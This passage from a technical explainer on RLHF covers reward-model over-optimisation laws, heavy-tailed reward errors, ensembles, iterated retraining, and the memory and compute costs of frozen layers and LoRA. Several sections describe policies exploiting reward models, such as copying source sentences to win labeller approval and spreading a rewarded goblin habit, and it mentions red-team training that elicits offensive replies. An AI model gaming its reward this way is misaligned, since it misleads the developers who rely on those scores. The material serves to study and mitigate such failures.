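The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Roughly, a describes how quickly quality improves and b how strongly over-optimisation counteracts this. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

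Larger reward models were more robust. For reinforcement learning, one value of *a* fit all reward model sizes, while *b* shrank smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

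Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in the training objective and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, as ending training early would have done. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In this experiment, the penalty limited the damage only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the result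 may depend heavily on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to responses unlike those in the training comparisons, where the reward model's rules, such as a preference for longer answers, stop working. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. If each score is a true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting a response that scores one point higher gains half a point of true value on average. More noise reduces this gain but never makes it negative.

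### What later experiments changed

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in quality than for the logarithm in the formula.

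Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed. The possible gain in true value then grows no faster than

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The first limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nothing is known about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The second limit applies even to a perfect reward model.

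To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. The fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

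If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The rule also implies that developers should let the policy drift further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to log M. There are two reasons for caution. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts. Aouad and colleagues also tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, rather than training a policy.

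### Labellers who preferred copied sentences

In all these experiments the gold score is correct by definition, so they cannot show what happens when the judgements themselves are flawed. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 when they trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. With 60,000 labels per task, the policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

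Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred a trivial method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the policy by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

Copying did make summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. A model trained by supervised learning on human summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries met that standard. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so the reward favoured copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

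Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, which accuracy does not explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers only checked whether a summary was copied, because this was a quick way to confirm its accuracy. The reward model learned the labellers' preference for copying and the policy learned to copy, so the policy did very well in comparisons judged by the same labellers. The team noticed the problem by measuring the copying directly and reading the summaries.

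### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also favour a detail that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that began with GPT-5.1, whose answers increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

The mentions of goblins were concentrated in one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of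 the datasets examined.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. This can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of response. OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and more raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons than expected.

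OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the spread comes from tracking word counts, and OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward for comparison. Transfer is still the most plausible explanation because the two rates of increase match. The audit linked one reward to one easily counted behaviour, whereas OpenAI could not say how much the new reward contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A subtler change in reasoning or tone would be much harder to trace.

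### Rare errors with extreme scores

A KL penalty offers protection only if reaching responses with very large errors requires a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it sometimes doesn't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

1. The reward model's score is the true value of a response plus an error.
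2. Among the reference model's responses, the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A probability of 1/t³ is an example. The total score is then heavy-tailed as well.
3. A policy can raise the probability of a score above t to 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. This adds about 10 or more to the average score.
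4. The KL cost of doing so is roughly (10/t) × log((10/t) / p), where p is the original probability of such a score. With a heavy tail, this cost approaches zero as t grows.
5. If true values are not heavy-tailed, a policy with a very small KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference model.

The table compares the cost for a heavy tail with the cost for an exponential tail, which counts as light.

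| Score threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost if p = 1/t³ (nats) | KL cost if p = e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty while being no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

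Whether the danger is real depends on step 2, so the paper examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. It measured their scores on 30,000 random token sequences and, for the larger model, on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions were consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reported a search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors could still exist.

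The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. If the starting policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 1,000 in an episode, a run of 2 million episodes sampled from it has about a 0.2% chance of including such a score. According to the paper, training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. In the online discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the result, a reader objected that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa agreed and revised the post to say that such policies could be "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible", but remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people cannot easily inspect.

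A bounded reward, such as a score passed through a sigmoid, rules out the problem but can create another when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares would get nearly the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so training would give it almost no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss in particular.

Another option is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At the optimum, the weight on a response grows as a power of its score above a threshold, rather than exponentially as under KL. They prove that for a broad family of heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits the gain in score. In their training experiments, the new penalty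 kept the policy's score closer to the gold score than KL did. However, they had to create the heavy tails artificially or attack the reward model, because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the over-optimisation that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments occurred because error and true value were not independent. Errors can cause such a decline even if they average zero at every level of quality. For example, if only mediocre responses have noisy scores, the highest scores go to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. The theorem is more relevant to rewards based on open-ended outcomes in the world, such as profits, than to the scores of current reward models.

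### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have labellers compare the policy's current responses, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons. In the three-response example, labellers would soon see many copies of C and mark them as worse.

Ziegler and colleagues compared labels collected throughout training with the same number collected only on the original model's outputs. With 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained on labels collected throughout in 64% of comparisons for Reddit summaries and 65% for news. For the style tasks, it made no difference when the labels were collected. The summarisation result is suggestive at best, because individual runs can vary a lot. In the same evaluation, people preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons.

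Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining over k rounds, each covering an equal share of the total distance d, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. A second round would add 0.69 × b × d, a third 0.41 × b × d and a fourth 0.29 × b × d. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, as predicted, but had not disappeared after the fourth, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size.

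The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting the policy from the SFT model was reliable but limited how far it could improve. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy or a mixture of earlier weights, the policy often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round, even with a better reward model. The labels in this study came from a gold model, so retraining could only bring the reward model closer to the truth. Retraining with labels from Ziegler and colleagues' labellers would have reinforced the copying.

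### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Reward models trained with different random seeds may make different mistakes. Suppose three models agree on A and B but score C at 3, 0 and −1. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the model that scores C at 3 has an average true value of −0.26. Using the mean of the three scores raises this to 0.50, and using the lowest score raises it to 0.65. If all three models score C at 3, combining their scores doesn't change the policy.

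Taking the lowest score is called worst-case optimisation. A milder alternative is to subtract a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from their mean. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that the worst-case rule can be too cautious. If C were the best response but one model wrongly scored it −1, the policy would learn to avoid it.

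*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with a gold model. According to a summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious ways of combining the reward models' scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. Wolf and colleagues write that plain averaging had limited benefit in the 2023 experiments.

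In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. For the smallest ones on Reddit summaries, accuracy was 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them.

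Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But the policies still exploited errors that all five models shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the chat assistant overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the resulting policy approaches the best policy for the average score. If that average is biased, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased score.

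Shared errors also weaken uncertainty penalties, because models that make the same mistake do not disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment with language reward models that all started from the same pretrained network, in which their disagreement was only weakly related to their actual error. Caution at one stage of training may even cause problems at a later one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to the reference model during DPO-style training exploited the reward more during later reinforcement learning.

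### Stopping at the right time

If the KL penalty and early stopping lead to the same trade-off, as Gao and colleagues found, early stopping takes less compute because it needs no reference model. But it is hard to tell when quality has peaked, because the training score keeps rising.

Developers often check progress with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this check can be too optimistic. When they used one reward model to select responses, other reward models with the same pretraining rated those responses higher than models with different pretraining did. A second reward model is therefore a better check if it is built from a different pretrained model. New human comparisons are a more direct check, provided the labellers have the time and instructions to judge what the developers care about.

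## Training part of the model and freezing the rest

PPO keeps a reference model, a reward model and a value model in memory alongside the policy, and an ensemble of reward models takes up even more memory. Memory therefore limits what many developers can train. One way to reduce memory use is to freeze most of the policy's weights.

A partly frozen policy still learns, unlike the reward model and the reference model, which are fully frozen. The policy uses all its weights to compute the probability of every token, but each update changes only the unfrozen ones.

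### What freezing changes

Freezing part of the policy leaves the reward and the objective unchanged, but it can change how close the policy gets to the optimum. The policy gradient has one component for each weight, and training drops the components for frozen weights.

In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose that training can change only the logit of C. The scores are still 0, 1 and 3, and the optimal probabilities 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559. But A stays 1.25 times as likely as B however C's logit changes, so the policy cannot reach that optimum. The best probabilities it can reach are 0.229, 0.183 and 0.589, which give an objective of 1.23 instead of 1.28. If only A's logit were frozen, the policy could still reach the optimum, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

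### How much memory training takes

A trained weight takes far more memory than a frozen one. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes needed to train with Adam, a widely used optimiser, in mixed precision. Mixed precision does most calculations with 16-bit numbers but applies the updates to 32-bit ones.

| Stored for each trained weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
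| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| A running average of the gradient | 4 |
| A running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A frozen weight needs only the first 2 bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses 16 bytes as its convention.

A 7-billion-parameter network takes 112 GB of memory if all its weights are trained and 14 GB if none are. PPO trains two networks and freezes two, so it needs 2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. GRPO has no value model, so with a learned reward model of the same size it needs 140 GB. Dropping the value model does not always save enough memory. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes GRPO training on a single 48 GB GPU, where full fine-tuning did not fit.

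These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps from the forward pass for backpropagation. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, whose weights, gradients and optimiser data take 24 GB. A batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens adds about 60 GB of activations. Recomputing most activations during backpropagation reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but takes about a third more computation.

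### Training only the top layers

A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. The simplest way to train part of it is to freeze the lower layers and train the upper ones. Training a fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 33.6 GB of memory (1.4 billion trained parameters at 16 bytes each, plus 5.6 billion frozen ones at 2 bytes each), instead of the 112 GB needed to train all of it.

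DeepMind trained part of the model and froze the rest in two systems from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. A classifier of offensive text supplied the reward. To save memory, they froze the first 64 of Gopher's 80 layers and trained the last 16. The policy and the value model shared all 80 layers, and the value model added a small network on top to predict the final reward at each token. Training only the last 16 layers raised the share of questions that drew an offensive reply from 8.7% before reinforcement learning to 42.3% after it, with the weakest KL penalty.

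The second system was Sparrow, whose base model, Chinchilla, also has 80 layers. Glaese and colleagues froze the bottom 64 layers whenever they fine-tuned Chinchilla, whether as a policy or as a reward model. Those layers stayed identical in every version, so all versions could share one copy. During reinforcement learning, five separate sets of 16 top layers used that copy.

| Set of top layers | Do its weights change during reinforcement learning? |
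|---|---|
| Policy, with a small value network on top | Yes |
| Reference model (the original Chinchilla layers) | No |
| Preference model trained on all comparisons | No |
| Preference model trained only on replies without web evidence | No |
| Rule model | No |

The system held 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers in memory, instead of the 5 × 80 = 400 that five separate models would have needed. Reinforcement learning changed only 16 of the 144.

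A shared trunk always saves memory, but it saves computation only when two networks process the same text. Sparrow's rule model processed the conversation inside a template that ended with a question about whether the agent had followed a given rule, so it could not reuse what the trunk had computed for the policy. But because the rule came after the conversation, the system processed the conversation once for all the rules and then only the last few words separately for each rule.

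Sharing layers may also lead reward models to make the same mistakes, though Glaese and colleagues did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, and Sparrow's three reward models also shared four fifths of their layers.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can adjust every layer while training far fewer weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze all of the original weights and added a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. If a layer ordinarily multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, with LoRA it computes

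h = W₀x + (α / r) × BAx

Here r is the rank, usually between 1 and a few hundred, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096, B is 4,096 × r, and their product BA is the same size as W₀. W₀ has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 in total, or 1/256 as many.

The saving comes from restricting the form of the correction. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. For a matrix of three rows and three columns, A might be (1, 2, −1) and B might be (0.1, 0, −0.2). The rows of BA are then (0.1, 0.2, −0.1), (0, 0, 0) and (−0.2, −0.4, 0.2). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of A. At rank 8, A has eight rows, and each row of BA can be any combination of them. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple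 enough to fit this form.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the policy starts out identical to the reference model and every log-ratio in the KL penalty is zero. The starting values also determine which matrix moves first. If g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output h, the gradients for the two matrices are

for B: (α / r) × g(Ax)ᵀ

for A: (α / r) × (Bᵀg)xᵀ

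where ᵀ turns rows into columns. At the first step B is zero, so A has no gradient and only B changes. From the second step both can change. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever move.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA for PPO on LLaMA 7B and found that the choice of α was critical. At rank 8, their α = 64 multiplies LoRA's update BA by 8, while the software's default of α = 1 divides it by 8. Using the default instead lowered the policy's win rate by about 6 points.

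Sun and colleagues applied rank-8 corrections to four attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. This set of corrections, called an adapter, has 32 × 4 × 65,536 = 8.4 million trained weights. The policy and the value model each need an adapter, which gives the total of 16.7 million that Sun and colleagues report, about 0.2% of the size of LLaMA 7B. At 16 bytes per weight, training an adapter takes 0.13 GB of memory, compared with 112 GB for a whole network.

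After training, a developer can add (α / r) × BA to W₀ and discard the adapter. The merged model has the same structure as the original and runs at the same speed.

### One backbone for several networks

LoRA leaves the original model's weights, often called the backbone, frozen, so the original model remains available throughout training. Running the policy with its adapter turned off produces the reference model's probabilities without a second copy of the model. With other adapters, the same backbone can also serve as the remaining networks, such as the reward model.

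| Network | Adapter on the shared backbone | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy adapter, in training | Next-token probabilities |
| Reference model | None | Next-token probabilities |
| Reward model | Reward adapter, trained earlier and now frozen | One score |
| Value model | Value adapter, in training | A prediction at each token |

*Efficient RLHF* does not use the reward adapter. Its base model already has a scoring layer, so with the adapters switched off it serves as both the reference model and the reward model. The paper reports memory use on each of eight GPUs for Llama 7B, which can be compared with the byte counts above. The software divided the optimiser's 12 bytes per trained weight among the eight GPUs, so each GPU held 5.5 bytes per trained weight in total.

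| Arrangement | Full-size networks | Calculated from byte counts (GB) | Reported for the models (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 105 | 111.8 (estimate) |
| LoRA, separate networks | 4 | 56 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, one shared backbone | 1 | 14 | 15.9 |

The calculation leaves out the adapters and assumes the model has exactly 7 billion parameters, but it comes close in every row. An intermediate option is to use two networks, with one backbone shared by the policy and the reference model and another shared by the value model and the reward model. This used about 20% less total memory than four separate networks.

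The team used the freed memory to process four examples at a time on each GPU instead of one. This cut the time per example from 18.75 seconds to 6.47, mostly by speeding up generation and scoring. The team also tried to save a little more memory by giving the policy and the value model a single joint adapter, but this made training unstable and produced a worse policy.

A reward model that shares a backbone with the policy must have the same size and pretraining as the policy. Replacing a small reward model with a shared one saves little memory. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model would take 12 GB at 2 bytes per weight, while the reference copy of its 175-billion-parameter policy would take 350 GB, so nearly all of the savings would come from removing the reference copy. Sharing also makes it harder to reset the reference model to the current policy, as some long runs do. The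 developer would have to merge the policy's adapter into the backbone, which would change the output of any reward model running on the same backbone.

### Why gradients still pass through frozen layers

LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces the number of trained weights. To update an adapter in the first layer, backpropagation has to work out how that layer's output affects the loss, and the effect runs through every layer above it. The gradient that each layer passes down to its input is

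W₀ᵀg + (α / r) × AᵀBᵀg

so the frozen matrix W₀ takes part in the calculation although it never changes. By contrast, no gradient passes through the frozen reward model.

Training an ordinary matrix takes three multiplications that use roughly equal amounts of compute. One computes the output, one passes the gradient back to the earlier layers, and one computes the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the last, which leaves about two thirds of the compute. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* also puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

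Training only the top layers lets backpropagation stop early. If only the last 16 of 80 layers are trained, the first 64 need no gradients. The table shows how many layers need each multiplication.

| What trains | Output | Gradient passed down | Gradient of the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| LoRA in all 80 layers | 80 | 80 | Close to 0 | About 160 |
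| Last 16 layers | 80 | 16 | 16 | 112 |

Training only the top layers changes many more weights than LoRA does but needs less computation per update. It also has to keep activations for only 16 layers.

LoRA requires storing some activations from every layer. *LST* (2022) divides stored activations into two groups of about equal size: the inputs needed to update each matrix and the derivatives needed to pass gradients through the network's nonlinear functions. LoRA can eliminate most of the first group but none of the second, so it saves at most about half of the activation memory. This limit casts doubt on an estimate in *Efficient RLHF* that activations take 12.5 GB with LoRA and 101.3 GB with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning exceeded the team's hardware, so they scaled the second figure up from a smaller model, and it may include more than activations.

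*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) reports that activations still dominate peak memory under LoRA. It instead trains a small network that runs beside the frozen model and takes the model's intermediate outputs as input. Gradients flow only through this side network, which cuts peak memory by roughly half. *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (2026) also trains a side network to save memory. Both papers concern fine-tuning in general, not RLHF specifically.

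### Measured savings

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in RLHF. They used Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro models on six datasets and put adapters on the attention matrices of the reward model, the policy and the value model. In the text tasks, the adapters contained less than 0.1% of the model's weights. The table gives LoRA's peak memory and speed relative to full fine-tuning, with memory as a percentage and speed as a multiple.

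| Task | Reward model: memory | Reward model: speed | Reinforcement learning: memory | Reinforcement learning: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 43% | 1.6× | 80% | 1.3× |
| Helpful replies | 48% | 1.5× | 75% | 1.15× |
| Reddit summaries | 50% | 1.7× | 75% | 1.15× |
| Chat summaries | – | – | 80% | 1.05× |
| Operating a phone | 56% | 1.9× | 74% | 1.2× |
| Questions about images | 74% | 1.15× | 74% | 1.24× |

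LoRA saves much less memory in reinforcement learning than the byte counts suggest. Going from 252 GB to 56 GB would cut memory use to 22% of the original, but Sidahmed and colleagues measured a cut to only 74% to 80%. LoRA does not shrink the frozen networks and removes at most part of the activations. The result also depends on the length of the texts and on the hardware. Changing the rank between 1 and 32 made no significant difference to memory or speed, because even the largest adapters held under 1% of the weights.

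The gain in speed is smaller for a similar reason. The reinforcement learning timings include generating responses, scoring them and running the reference model, none of which updates weights. In *Efficient RLHF*'s LoRA run with separate networks, updates took 1.52 of the 18.75 seconds per example, so eliminating that time entirely would have made the run only 9% faster.

Sun and colleagues used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B with PPO on two 80 GB GPUs, whereas the AlpacaFarm library needed eight. One GPU held the policy and the value model. The other held the reference model and the reward model, and was idle much of the time. Sun and colleagues could not run full fine-tuning, so they compared their model with one that AlpacaFarm's developers had released.

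In newer systems, LoRA also reduces the amount of data sent between machines. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software in which separate engines generate the responses, so the trainer must send the policy's new weights to those engines after each update. With LoRA, it sends only the adapter. For a 7-billion-parameter policy with adapters like those of Sun and colleagues, it would send 17 MB per update instead of 14 GB. An experimental feature trains several adapters at once on a single backbone and mixes their examples in one batch. LoRA does not reduce the work of generating responses, and it works only if the trainer and the generation engine support the same adapter modules.

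### What large laboratories do

Little is publicly known about which weights the largest developers train in their current products. Sun and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their RLHF code proprietary. The clearest evidence from a large laboratory still comes from DeepMind's two 2022 systems. Also in 2022, Hugging Face wrote that developers were tuning "some or all" of the weights because training every weight of a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters was too expensive, and that how many to freeze was an open research question. Sidahmed and colleagues worked at Google and used its models, but their experiment does not show how Google trains the versions it releases.

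Memory limits don't settle the question either, because a developer with many GPUs can fit a large model in memory another way. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method splits the weights, gradients and optimiser data evenly among the GPUs, but increases communication between them by about 50%. Spread over 64 GPUs, the 252 GB in the PPO example comes to less than 4 GB each. A large laboratory can therefore train every weight of a model that a small team could only train with LoRA.

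Even with ample memory, a developer may prefer adapters because they are quick to set up and to move between machines, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB as one backbone with 100 adapters, compared with 35 TB as separate models. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), also cites evidence that LoRA can match the policy quality of full fine-tuning in RLHF.

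## What training fewer weights does to the result

LoRA saves memory by restricting how the policy's weights can change. The policy might therefore earn less reward than under full fine-tuning, but it might drift less from the reference model. Most of the evidence on both points comes from training on automatically checked answers, not from ordinary RLHF.

### Does LoRA reach the same reward?

The most careful comparison is *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). It varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. A single shared learning rate would have favoured whichever method it suited.

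For reinforcement learning, the team trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded correct final answers. They avoided Qwen models at first because Qwen's pretraining data already improves mathematical ability, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning added. At the best learning rate for each method, LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning within the noise of the runs, even at rank 1. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a harder problem set, the learning curves were almost identical for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank. In both kinds of run, responses grew longer and began to include backtracking and self-checks.

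In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first but fell behind on large datasets. Adapters with lower rank fell behind sooner.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In runs of under about 100 steps, the ratio was closer to 15, because B starts at zero and changes to A have little effect until B grows. Thinking Machines Lab has no good explanation for the factor of ten, and its attempt to derive the ratio gives the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and α = 32. Rank makes little difference to the best rate. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the first update has the same expected size at every rank.

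Where the adapters go matters more. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. In supervised fine-tuning, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with about the same number of trained weights (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further. Sun et al. and Sidahmed et al. adapted only attention matrices in their RLHF experiments, so their results may understate what LoRA can do.

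### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines Lab had expected low ranks to be enough, because policy gradient training provides very little information for the weights to store. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example is a target, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about one bit per token. An episode of reinforcement learning, by contrast, supplies only one reward, however long the response is.

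The formal argument starts from the update for one response, which is its advantage A times ∇log π(y | x). The gradient depends only on the policy and the response, and the system has both before it computes the reward. Only the advantage can reveal anything new about the reward function R. Therefore

information about R in one update ≤ H(A)

where H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is at most one bit. The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so they supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight, which would give the adapter almost 19 times the capacity it needs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 5.3 million episodes, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA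 could reproduce its results too.

Each result carries at most one bit, and for many prompts it carries less. A result carries one bit if the policy answers the question correctly half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and none if the policy always fails.

A learned reward model raises the limit on information per episode because its score is graded. A score with 256 distinguishable values carries at most 8 bits, and one stored as a 16-bit number carries at most 16. At 8 bits per episode, the 2 million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues ran could supply up to 16 million bits. An adapter storing two bits per weight would need 8 million weights to hold them, or roughly rank 3 on Llama 3.1 8B. By this count, low-rank adapters still have enough capacity, though with less to spare. The extra bits describe the reward model, including its errors, so not all of them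 are worth learning.

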